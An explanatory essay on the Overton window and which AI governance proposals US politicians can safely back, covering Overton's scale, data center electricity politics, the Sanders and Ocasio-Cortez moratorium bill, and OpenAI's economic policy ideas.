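# Which AI policy proposals politicians take seriously: the Overton window and advanced AI

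## The Overton window and how to tell what lies inside it

The Overton window is the range of policies on an issue that politicians can back at a given time without expecting to lose public support. It is named after Joseph P. Overton (1960–2003), who developed the idea in the mid-1990s. Overton was an engineer who became senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. Journalists, activists and politicians on the left and the right now use the term to describe how a proposal that once sounded absurd becomes law, or how a law that once had wide support becomes one that nobody will defend.

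Proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) span an unusually wide range, from writing no rules for AI at all to forbidding companies from building the most powerful systems, with many positions in between. Politicians can back some of these at little risk, but backing others would hurt them politically. Sorting them requires a clear idea of what the Overton window is and some agreement on what counts as evidence that a policy lies inside it. Overton left little guidance on the evidence.

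### Overton's scale

The idea began as a fundraising aid. Joseph Lehman, Overton's colleague and later the center's president, recalled in *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, a segment of the public radio show On the Media, that donors understood why they should give money to lawmakers but not to a think tank, which has no vote in the legislature. Overton made a prop to explain, which Lehman demonstrated to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site that the center publishes. Overton wrote the numbers 0 to 100 down the side of a legal pad to represent tax rates, then covered them with a piece of plastic that had an opening showing only 30 to 60, the rates a politician would consider. Anyone who wanted a 20 percent rate first had to slide the plastic until it showed 20 to 50. Overton called this the "window of political possibilities". After he died in a plane crash in 2003, colleagues renamed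 it the Overton window.

The prop is based on two observations that Lehman sets out in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*. First, one can arrange the possible policies on any topic in order, from the least government intervention to the most. Second, lawmakers cannot vote for whatever they like, because voters may remove them at the next election. Overton drew the scale vertically, with "more free" at the top, so that nobody would mistake it for the political left and right. According to Lehman (2009), the acceptable policies at any moment form an unbroken range on the scale. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because it means that if voters will accept a light rule and a heavy one, they will accept everything in between.

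Russell (2006), the center's earliest published account for general readers, compares the scale to a yardstick standing on end. It traces the reasoning to public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats politicians as self-interested, like everyone else. A legislator who wants to be re-elected, or to leave the party strong for a successor, will stay inside the window even when a policy outside it would work better.

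The standard illustration is schooling. The Mackinac Center lists sixteen policies, from no government policy on school attendance to a rule that all children attend federally controlled schools. Between them are vouchers, regulated homeschooling, charter schools and a requirement to attend the nearest public school. Virtually no American politician supports either end. Russell writes that in Michigan in the 1980s, private schools were part of the status quo and a politician could propose small changes to the rules on homeschooling, but not charter schools. By 2006 charter schools were well established. The lower edge of the window had also moved, so a politician who wanted to take those freedoms away would have been in trouble. The window can move in either direction. In another account, the Mackinac Center cites health care as a field that has grown more centralized.

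Politicians mostly follow these movements. In Lehman's account, social change comes first, then political change, then policy. Lehman says the exceptions, politicians who back something outside the window before it has shifted, are either rare leaders who move the window by themselves or people who invite a very hard re-election campaign.

Joshua Treviño, a conservative commentator, later added a ladder of acceptance with six degrees: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy (quoted in Stone 2026, *Looking through the Overton window*). Mises Wire defines "unthinkable" as too radical for public discussion and "radical" as outside mainstream debate, though activists discuss it. People often confuse this ladder with Overton's scale, which ranks policies by how much government they involve. Treviño's ladder ranks them by how well the public receives them, so a policy can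 climb it without changing. In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, the commentator Matthew Yglesias places same-sex marriage on the border of radical and unthinkable in 1991 and at "acceptable" or even "sensible" by 2003, when plenty of people would happily argue for it but it could not yet win elections. It later became popular, and then law.

By Overton's test, same-sex marriage was still outside the window in 2003, although it had reached the "acceptable" rung, which Treviño counts as inside. But Laura Marsh, in The New Republic, puts "acceptable" policies just outside the window. Given this disagreement, the safest course is to use the electoral definition, under which a policy is inside the window if a mainstream politician could support it at little risk.

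### Hallin's spheres and Kingdon's policy windows

People confuse the Overton window with two similar, older ideas in the study of politics. One concerns the press and comes from *The Uncensored War* (1986), Daniel Hallin's study of how American media covered Vietnam. Hallin drew the coverage of political views as a doughnut. The hole is the sphere of consensus, where journalists assume that everyone agrees. The ring is the sphere of legitimate debate, where they report both sides. Outside the ring is the sphere of deviance, where they ignore a view or present it as unworthy of a hearing.

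Journalists sort views in Hallin's model and voters sort them in Overton's, so the two models can classify the same view differently. Jay Rosen, a press critic, argues in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009) that political reporters take their sense of consensus from the professional political class in Washington and then present it as the country's. The press can therefore treat a view that most citizens hold as a fringe one. Hallin, replying to Rosen, doubted that opinion on the internet was any closer to what the public thinks. Press coverage of an AI proposal is thus weak evidence about the electoral risk of supporting it, though the tone in which people dismiss a proposal is somewhat informative.

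The other idea is the policy window, from the political scientist John Kingdon. He described three streams that run through government more or less independently: problems that people want solved, solutions that experts have prepared, and the political mood. Occasionally the three come together, often through the work of an advocate whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, and a measure can pass for a short time. That period is the policy window, whereas the Overton window is a range of options. A proposal may stay inside the Overton window for a decade without being adopted because no event makes anyone act on it.

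A crisis can affect both windows at once, which explains some of the confusion between them. Lehman's example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Within weeks, officials imposed business closures, mask mandates and travel bans that the public would not have tolerated a month earlier. The emergency gave governments a reason to act quickly (Kingdon's window) and changed what voters would put up with (Overton's). Tolerance later faded in some places, and the argument over the measures resumed.

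Commentators also use Overton's name for a tactic in which activists demand something extreme to make a smaller demand look moderate. Lehman calls this a misunderstanding.

### A scale for AI policy

Applying Overton's method to AI requires deciding what "more government" means. The most useful measure is how much control public authorities have over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. The main proposals can then be ranked in seven levels.

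| Rung | What it means for a frontier AI company | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | Only general law applies, such as the law on fraud or negligence | The company |
| Voluntary promises | The company announces what it will do, and no AI law punishes it for failing | The company |
| Disclosure | A law makes the company publish safety plans and report incidents | The company |
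| Audits | An independent outside body examines the company's safety and security claims, with access to non-public information | The company, with the auditor's findings in hand |
| Pre-release approval | The company may not release a model, or must withdraw it, unless a public authority is satisfied that it is safe | A public authority |
| Pause | Companies stop developing more capable models for a set time or until some condition holds | The law, until the pause ends |
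| Ban | Companies may not build a certain kind of system at all | The law, with no end date |

Proposals on the last rung usually target superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. The word is ambiguous in the United States, because the administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI since September 2026. A politician who promises to support "Super Intelligence" may only mean existing AI such as chatbots.

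The biggest step on the scale is from audits to approval, because approval takes the decision to release a model away from the company and gives it to somebody else. Up to and including audits, the company still makes that decision, however much it must reveal.

The order is less clear toward the top. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's products on sale, whereas an approval rule would affect every new frontier model, so a company might find the ban less restrictive for now. Audits and government testing can also be voluntary, which makes them less strict than they sound. It is also hard to rank a law that places severe duties on five companies against one that places mild duties on five thousand. Tax rates have none of these problems, which may be why Overton chose them for the legal pad.

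Some prominent AI proposals do not belong on the scale. Policy on electricity for data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, is one example. A government can refuse permission to build them, connect them to the grid faster, or make their owners pay for new power plants. None of these choices determines whether anyone checks a model before its release, and a legislator could oppose every AI-specific rule while insisting that data centers cover their own power costs. Redistribution is also a separate topic. A public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns citizens share, pays out more if AI companies prosper, so its supporters may want AI to advance quickly. Overton's method can accommodate these proposals because it calls for one scale per topic. Speaking of a single Overton window on AI wrongly implies that a shift on electricity prices brings a ban closer.

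A single line may not be enough even for the safety proposals. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, replace it with a two-axis chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks that slow this transformation, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organizations need to change. People in the top left expect superintelligence to sweep the bottlenecks away. They include many chief executives of AI companies and, as the three researchers note with some surprise, several of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI progress as the main way to stay safe. People in the bottom right treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit them, for example by keeping AI out of legal advice. The top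 right, the "missing" quadrant, is for people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

The chart shows that people at opposite ends of the seven-step scale, such as a chief executive who wants no binding rules and a campaigner who wants a ban, may agree on nearly everything about where AI is heading. If a frightening event convinced them both that the danger was close, one of them might move far up the scale without passing through the middle. The scale also leaves out much of what Kapoor and colleagues favor, such as making society more resilient to AI's harms or redesigning the rules for testing drugs so that AI's discoveries reach patients sooner. However, their essay also announces a new research organization and places it in the quadrant the essay recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had argued earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that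 it is hard to find a middle ground between their outlook and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses humans.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores AI policies on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Carvão, Adler and colleagues built the instrument because debates on AI policy tend to split into two camps. It measures what a bill emphasizes, not whether a politician could survive voting for it.

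A single line from less to more public control over frontier AI is enough to place a proposal, because legislators vote yes or no on a particular bill, which either increases that control or reduces it. The line is poor at predicting who will form a coalition, and Lehman's assumption that acceptable policies sit next to each other on it is especially doubtful. Voters might well accept both light disclosure rules and a ban on something that frightens them, but distrust a licensing agency, which falls between the two.

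### Two objections

An obvious objection is that the theory is circular. If politicians pass only what lies inside the window, and the proof that something lay inside is that politicians passed it, the theory can never be wrong. The Mackinac Center's own explanation comes close to this. It infers that Prohibition was inside the window because alcohol became illegal, and that the extremes of the school scale are outside because nobody endorses them. Lehman's treatment of exceptions has the same weakness, since he can count a politician who steps outside the window and wins as a leader who moved it, and one who loses as evidence that the window was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes the conservative writer David French as saying that Donald Trump smashed the window outright. Asked about Trump on the radio, Lehman replied that he was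 "not a very clean example", which may be true, but a theory of what politicians dare to say should still be able to account for him.

There is also no body of research to rely on. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel looked for Overton's original article and reported in *The Philosophical Overton Window* (2018) that there was none, and that there was no systematic evidence that voicing extreme positions shifts opinion. Schwitzgebel still thought the effect was plausible. Testing it would require first deciding which positions count as extreme, then separately measuring whether opinion moved.

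The best reply to the charge of circularity is to define the window by the penalty for leaving it. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) does this in computer simulations of people exchanging opinions. Attitudes are numbers, with zero in the center. A "hard" window has a fixed width *w*, and anyone who expresses an attitude farther than *w*/2 from zero incurs a fixed penalty. The limits of a "soft" window are the highest and lowest attitudes that a person remembers others expressing, so it widens when somebody expresses an attitude outside it. In both versions people can express attitudes outside the window and accept the penalty, so the window exists whether or not anyone stays within it. This definition does not show that real politicians face such penalties, or that they judge them correctly.

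Surveys can supply part of what is missing, since they record opinion separately from legislation. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* tracked public support for 35 moral policies. Support tended to rise for policies that had stronger arguments by the researchers' measure and to fall for the others, with a correlation of 0.79. This fits Overton's picture of a public that slowly changes its mind, and the evidence doesn't depend on which policies became law.

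Other evidence suggests the reverse, that laws shape opinion. *Acceptability of policies targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity*, a systematic review, found that the public generally likes intrusive policies less but accepts them more over time. Stone gives the British example of the Bank of England, which Tony Blair's government made independent without having promised to in its manifesto. Today only 30 percent of the public would bring the bank back under state control. If passing a law makes it more acceptable, support measured afterwards is poor evidence of how acceptable it was when legislators voted.

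Marsh objects instead that the concept favors the political center. People who use it treat the old consensus as the natural position and everything else as a departure. They also credit activists with moving opinion and overlook the voters who hold those opinions. In Marsh's account, Trump did not need to move the consensus to the right in 2016, because a bloc of voters already liked his proposals. A divided country may also have no consensus. Marsh argues that Republican and Democratic voters have different windows and that "on the national level, there is no window".

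Overton's defenders have a good answer to the charge of flattery. Lehman points out that putting tax rates in order implies nothing about which rate is best, and the Mackinac Center invented the window to promote ideas that were outside it. Calling a policy outside the window describes its risk for a politician, and the policy may still be right. Marsh has the stronger case on the divided electorate, and the sensible response is to say whose window one means. A proposal can be safe for a Democrat in California and dangerous for a Republican in Texas, and it is useful to know when only one party's politicians can safely back it.

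### Five signs

Lehman concedes that the exact edge of the window is "a judgment call". The judgment is easier to check if it is based on the same kinds of evidence each time, and five kinds are available for most AI proposals.

- Who backs it. Support counts for most when it comes from both parties and from people who must soon face voters in a close race. A retiring senator risks nothing. This sign is the closest to the definition, though politicians may misjudge what their voters think.
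- How far it has got. A proposal may be a speech, a bill, a bill that has cleared one chamber, a signed law, or a law that officials enforce. Used alone this sign brings the circle back, so it needs company.
- What AI companies say. They may endorse a measure, stay quiet, ask for changes or spend money to kill it. An endorsement lowers the risk for a politician, but a company may also endorse a mild rule to head off a harsh one.
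- What polls show. The wording of the question matters a great deal, and so does salience, which is how important voters find the issue. Seventy percent support from people who will never vote on the subject protects nobody.
- How opponents answer it. Opponents who argue about cost, thresholds or which agency should be in charge are treating a proposal as a serious option. If they can laugh it off, or refuse to discuss it, they still regard it as what Hallin would call deviant.

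The signs will often conflict. The proposal is then near the edge of the window, and saying which signs conflict is more informative than classifying it as inside or outside.

National Prohibition in the United States shows how these signs work. In January 1919, the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making and selling alcoholic drinks. An amendment needs the support of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so the backing was broad, and it included members of both parties. Modern opinion polls did not yet exist, but voters in a number of states had already approved bans in referendums, including Michigan in 1916. Opponents made serious arguments about lost tax revenue and states' rights. Brewers and distillers fought the amendment, but every other sign puts Prohibition inside the window in 1919, so a rich industry's opposition does not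 by itself keep a policy out.

The country had repealed the amendment by December 1933. Lehman says the movement behind Prohibition was not strong enough to sustain it, which is true but easy to say in hindsight. The contrast with drunk driving is more useful. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, when public attitudes were lenient (Mackinac Center, 2025). The campaign took decades, and all fifty states now have tough penalties. An American politician today can safely call for stricter drunk driving laws but would not be taken seriously for proposing to ban alcohol.

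Saying that a policy is inside the window therefore means little without a date and a country. Several Muslim-majority countries prohibit the sale of alcohol today. Sometimes even naming the country is not specific enough, since Mississippi kept statewide prohibition until 1966, 33 years after national Prohibition ended.

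## Electricity for data centers

Electricity was the first part of AI policy on which both parties in Washington agreed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors safeguards on AI, dates the agreement to the second half of 2024. By then, according to the group's *Star-Spangled AI*, the American AI community and much of the government accepted that advanced AI would need far more power. The parties agreed on little else about AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

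The agreement covered building more power plants and transmission lines and issuing permits faster. It did not settle who would pay or which towns would have data centers nearby. By 2026 those questions were causing trouble for politicians in both parties, and some Democrats in Congress wanted to halt data center construction.

Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, Enlit World reported in April 2026. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable, which reported the projection in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, adds that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what their grids can now support, and that some will never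 be built. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, cites a projection that data centers will use between 9.5 and 15.3 percent of U.S. electricity by 2030. Utilities have to commit money to new power plants and lines before anyone knows where in that range demand will fall.

### How a data center gets power

A data center developer first asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size. Developers of the largest new sites request a gigawatt or more, roughly the average consumption of 800,000 American homes. Engineers then study whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can carry the load. In much of the country, a regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network and the power market across several states, takes part in the study. If the existing grid can't carry the load, it has to be expanded. A new transmission line may need consent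 from every state it crosses, and a new power plant has to wait for its own connection study. The developer also needs local zoning approval and usually environmental permits, for example for backup generators. Companies can often build a data center faster than the grid can supply it with power.

Federal, state, and local governments share control over data centers and their electricity supply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. State commissions set the rates that homes and businesses pay, and towns and counties decide what can be built within their borders. Congress can therefore speed up a federal permit without changing electricity bills or local zoning.

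Utilities have traditionally spread the cost of grid upgrades across all their customers, on the reasoning that everyone uses the grid. This is hard to defend when a single customer causes the expense. A growing number of states have adopted large-load tariffs, special rates that typically require very large customers to sign long contracts with minimum payments. These payments make other customers less likely to have to cover the cost if a data center closes early or uses less power than its owner forecast.

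### What both parties accepted

Congress acted on power generation first. In July 2024 Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which speeds up the licensing of nuclear reactors and had passed the Senate 88 to 2. Later that month a Senate committee voted 15 to 4 for a bill from Joe Manchin, an independent, and John Barrasso, a Republican, to shorten environmental reviews and strengthen federal power to approve interstate transmission lines. The bill expired at the end of the year. AI gave both parties a new reason to support the provisions in these measures, though neither was written mainly with AI in mind.

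On January 14, 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to make federal land available for AI data centers and the clean power to run them. ARI praised the order for promoting clean energy and reserving space for smaller companies. Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20 and revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. His replacement order still supported building data centers on federal land with faster permits, but it favored gas, coal and nuclear power over wind and solar.

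In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting very large customers to the grid, a matter that states and utilities had mostly handled. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to fix their own rules. The order fell short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash", as Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. The Department of Energy (2026) still praised the order. FERC commissioner David LaCerte called the order "a statement of duty" that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, according to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

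The operators filed their plans in November. PJM, the largest, covers all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia. It proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on customers that can cut their use when demand is high, rules for data centers that bring their own generation, and making costs easier to see (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

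### Why agreement was easy

None of this required a new kind of government power. Agencies have leased federal land and issued energy permits for generations, and legislators know the arguments about both. The projects also create visible jobs for electricians and construction workers within months, and those workers' unions have influence with Democrats. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was speaking to union leaders in July 2026 when he said that the party's senators "have not said, 'Don't build data centers'".

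Rivalry with China also gave both parties a patriotic reason to support more electricity for data centers. In its January 2025 "economic blueprint", OpenAI warned, according to ARI, that the country must attract $175 billion in investment or risk Chinese dominance in AI. OpenAI also asked for special economic zones with rapid permitting. ARI endorsed the zones, though it criticized much of the document because OpenAI offered few safety commitments and wanted federal law to override state safety rules. OpenAI included grid expansion again in its April 2026 policy list.

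Perhaps most important, a politician can support more electricity supply without believing any forecast about what AI will become. The energy industry behaves the same way. Resources, a magazine from the research institute Resources for the Future, reported that side-stage talk at the industry's largest annual gathering, CERAWeek, was mostly about how to meet AI's demand for power in 2026, and that attendees had little to say about how governments should manage AI. Forecasts of demand for AI do matter, however, because if demand disappoints, someone will still have to pay for the new plants and power lines, which leads to the argument over bills.

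Grid expansion also gives AI companies something they want, while nearly every other AI proposal restricts them. Agreement on energy is therefore weak evidence that politicians are ready to regulate the companies.

### Who pays

The clearest figures on bills come from PJM. It holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a later year, and customers eventually cover the cost. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, recalculated the 2025–26 auction as if data centers did not exist. Without them, the $14.7 billion total would have been $9.3 billion lower. That difference is about $140 for each of the roughly 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

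IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026) reports, citing "one analysis," that power costs rose 267 percent over five years in areas crowded with data centers. Bloomberg published the same figure in 2025 for wholesale prices in the worst-affected places. Household bills rise much less than wholesale prices because they also cover wires and other fixed costs.

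Data centers do not always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to see smaller price increases, because utilities spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. This effect depends on the grid having spare capacity, and PJM was running short.

In a shortage, grid operators must also decide whose power to cut first. PJM wanted to curtail large customers that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

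Politicians of both parties have answered complaints about electricity bills by promising that data centers will pay their own way. In early 2026, the White House called in technology executives and obtained voluntary commitments on energy use and costs. In Congress, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, put the promise into a bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act. The House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026 (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*).

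The bill does less than the vote suggests, because it only requires states to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them, and a state could reject that standard, according to Siegel (2026) in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*. Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) describes the bill more strongly, as ensuring that companies are responsible for the power and upgrades they need. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners judged that the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing with large-load tariffs, and thought it unlikely to pass the Senate before the November elections, according to Howland (2026) in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

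Even so, only three members of the House voted against the principle. The data center industry had objected to late changes in the text (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*), but this made no visible difference to the result. The remaining disagreement is over how binding the duty should be and who should enforce it.

### Who hosts

Local refusals have been harder to manage, because a company cannot settle them by paying for a substation. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 from January to March, worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups more than doubled over the same months, and they now exist in 49 states. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*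 (2026) puts the second-quarter count at 45 projects worth $68 billion.

Another organization, Relae, counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, and put the lost investment at $64 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) attributes the cancellations to seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers. Relae's count excludes delays, so it does not show that opposition fell after the spring. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer refused in one county may build in another. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the cancellations as real but reports that construction starts are still rising sharply.

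Some governments now restrict data centers before any developer proposes one, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of enacting the first. New York imposed the first in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, paused new data center permits while officials worked on rules about costs and the environment.

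On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other limits, and rejected every measure in favor of data centers (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Six earlier local votes in 2026 also went against data centers. Places that hold these votes are not typical, since a town seldom votes on data centers unless residents are already angry about one.

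Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans oppose data centers, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, according to Cohen. But Gallup appears to have asked about construction in the respondent's own area, and many people who oppose a data center nearby may accept one elsewhere. A Bowling Green State University poll in October 2026 measured support for a moratorium more directly, and found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

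*Resources* compares the resistance with earlier fights over pipelines, gas drilling and solar farms. People want a say in what gets built near them and something in return for a big change. Oil and gas fields often have local support because they bring well-paid jobs, royalties for landowners and money for schools. One large solar project in Indiana overcame opposition with tax revenue, lease payments and sheep or cattle grazing among the panels. Data centers can pay a lot of property tax, but they employ few people once construction ends, and companies often negotiate the tax away. If the comparison holds, better terms would win over some towns, but not residents who object to AI itself.

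Trump was harsher in September 2026, when he said that communities opposed to data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (quoted in Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). Many of those communities are rural and vote Republican.

### The moratorium bill

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers nationwide. The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. It would also stop work already under way and upgrades to existing sites.

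The halt would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project, and the jobs it creates are union jobs.

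One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Until then, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's finances, water, power, noise and wages. The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean every country.

Electricity is a small part of the case for the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill's findings cite sixteen warnings or calls for action, mostly about lost jobs, surveillance, human extinction and the need for regulation, and only one mentions power use. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Sanders's office, calls the measure "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". A moratorium on new data centers is an indirect way to pause AI development, since companies could keep training models in the ones they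 have. A legislator who only wants lower electricity bills would also have to accept federal approval of AI products and a new economic settlement as conditions for resuming construction.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, had answered an earlier call by Sanders for a moratorium. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), which his office published in February, he argues that no amount of regulation will stop AI and that slowing down would let China write the rules. Because companies want speed most, he proposes that Congress create a single permitting process and give faster approval to those that build their own power supply or pay for the grid improvements they need. The bill's export ban is meant to address the concern about China, but it would also cut off allies, and China makes some chips of its own. Liccardo's plan has a different weakness, which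 is that it offers nothing to a town that does not want a data center, whatever the company offers to pay.

Few colleagues joined Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez in backing a moratorium on AI data centers. According to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version only on June 24, and her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, offered a rival resolution with a "bill of rights" on data centers.

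A national moratorium gained a more important supporter the same day, when Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for one during debate on milder bills. Half a dozen towns in his district had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected large projects. A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) described the idea as still "radioactive" among lawmakers. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said it was not a position he had articulated. Castor said, "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" By late July, Pallone described the moratorium as a threat to use if Congress would not agree on pollution rules, siting standards and protection for ratepayers.

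The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. On November 17, two newly elected members joined Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, and Chellie Pingree of Maine in calling for the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Pingree, who was not an original cosponsor, mainly cited energy prices, pollution and the strain on the grid. Trump still favors building data centers and could veto the bill.

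### The five signs applied

| Sign | Expanding the grid | A national moratorium on new data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Who backs it | Biden, Trump and leading members of both parties | Sanders and a small group of House Democrats, with Pallone holding it in reserve |
| How far it has got | Executive orders, FERC orders and a law on nuclear licensing | Bills introduced in both chambers |
| What AI companies say | OpenAI has asked for it repeatedly | The industry's allies call it economic self-sabotage |
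| What polls show | Strong opposition to having the data centers nearby | A large majority for a temporary ban in Ohio |
| How opponents answer it | They argue about fuel and about who pays | Democratic leaders keep their distance, and others offer milder rules |

Grid expansion was inside the Overton window for both parties in December 2026, but politicians who promised more power also had to promise that data centers would cover the cost, which they didn't have to do in late 2024. Even Republican leaders who praised the industry made that promise. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". Democrats won in many places that year for many reasons, so his win is only weak evidence of how much that label hurts a candidate.

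Polls and local votes suggested support for a national moratorium, but party leaders avoided it and the administration opposed it. It was outside the Overton window for Republicans in Congress and near the edge for Democrats, who could support it safely in some districts but not yet as a party. A local moratorium was well inside the window in much of the country, including conservative areas. Local moratoriums are easier to support because a county commissioner answers only to the people who would have lived beside the data center, while a member of Congress must also answer to construction unions and voters worried about China.

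## Public wealth funds, new taxes and other plans for economic change

One condition in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill was that workers share in the gains from AI. Plans for sharing those gains have a more unusual mix of supporters than plans for electricity. OpenAI's thirteen-page "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", published on April 6, 2026, suggested a publicly owned investment fund, higher taxes on capital and trials of a four-day working week. In June, President Trump said the public might own stakes in AI companies, and Senator Sanders introduced a bill to take half of the companies' shares.

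Plans for economic change from AI were barely on the federal agenda before 2026. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the resulting proposals "a soup, not a plan" and attributes the new interest to public anxiety and election-year competition for voters.

### OpenAI's twenty ideas

Eleven of the ideas in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* concern the economy:

1. Give workers a formal say in how employers use AI.
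2. Help workers start AI-powered businesses, with shared tools and financing.
3. Treat access to AI as essential infrastructure.
4. Shift taxes toward capital and gains from AI.
5. Create a public wealth fund in which every citizen has a stake.
6. Expand the electricity grid faster, with public and private money.
7. Turn productivity gains into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours.
8. Repair existing safety nets, and add support that expands automatically when AI disrupts enough jobs.
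9. Detach health care, retirement and training benefits from employers.
10. Create more jobs in care, education and community services.
11. Build a network of AI-enabled laboratories.

The other nine concern safety and accountability:

12. Develop tools to detect and prevent misuse of AI in areas such as hacking and biology.
13. Let people verify what an AI system produced and who answers for it.
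14. Set auditing standards, and prepare to require audits of a few highly capable models.
15. Write plans for containing a dangerous model.
16. Encourage AI companies to build the public interest into their governance.
17. Limit how governments themselves use AI.
18. Give the public a structured way to influence how AI systems behave.
19. Have companies report failures and near misses to the authorities.
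20. Link national AI institutes in an international network.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the document a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI included no tax rates or cost estimates, so predicting the effects of its economic proposals requires assumptions.

### The public wealth fund

OpenAI wants policymakers and AI companies to decide together how to provide the fund's starting capital. The fund would then buy long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in the firms that use their products. People who own no shares would also gain if AI made those companies more valuable.

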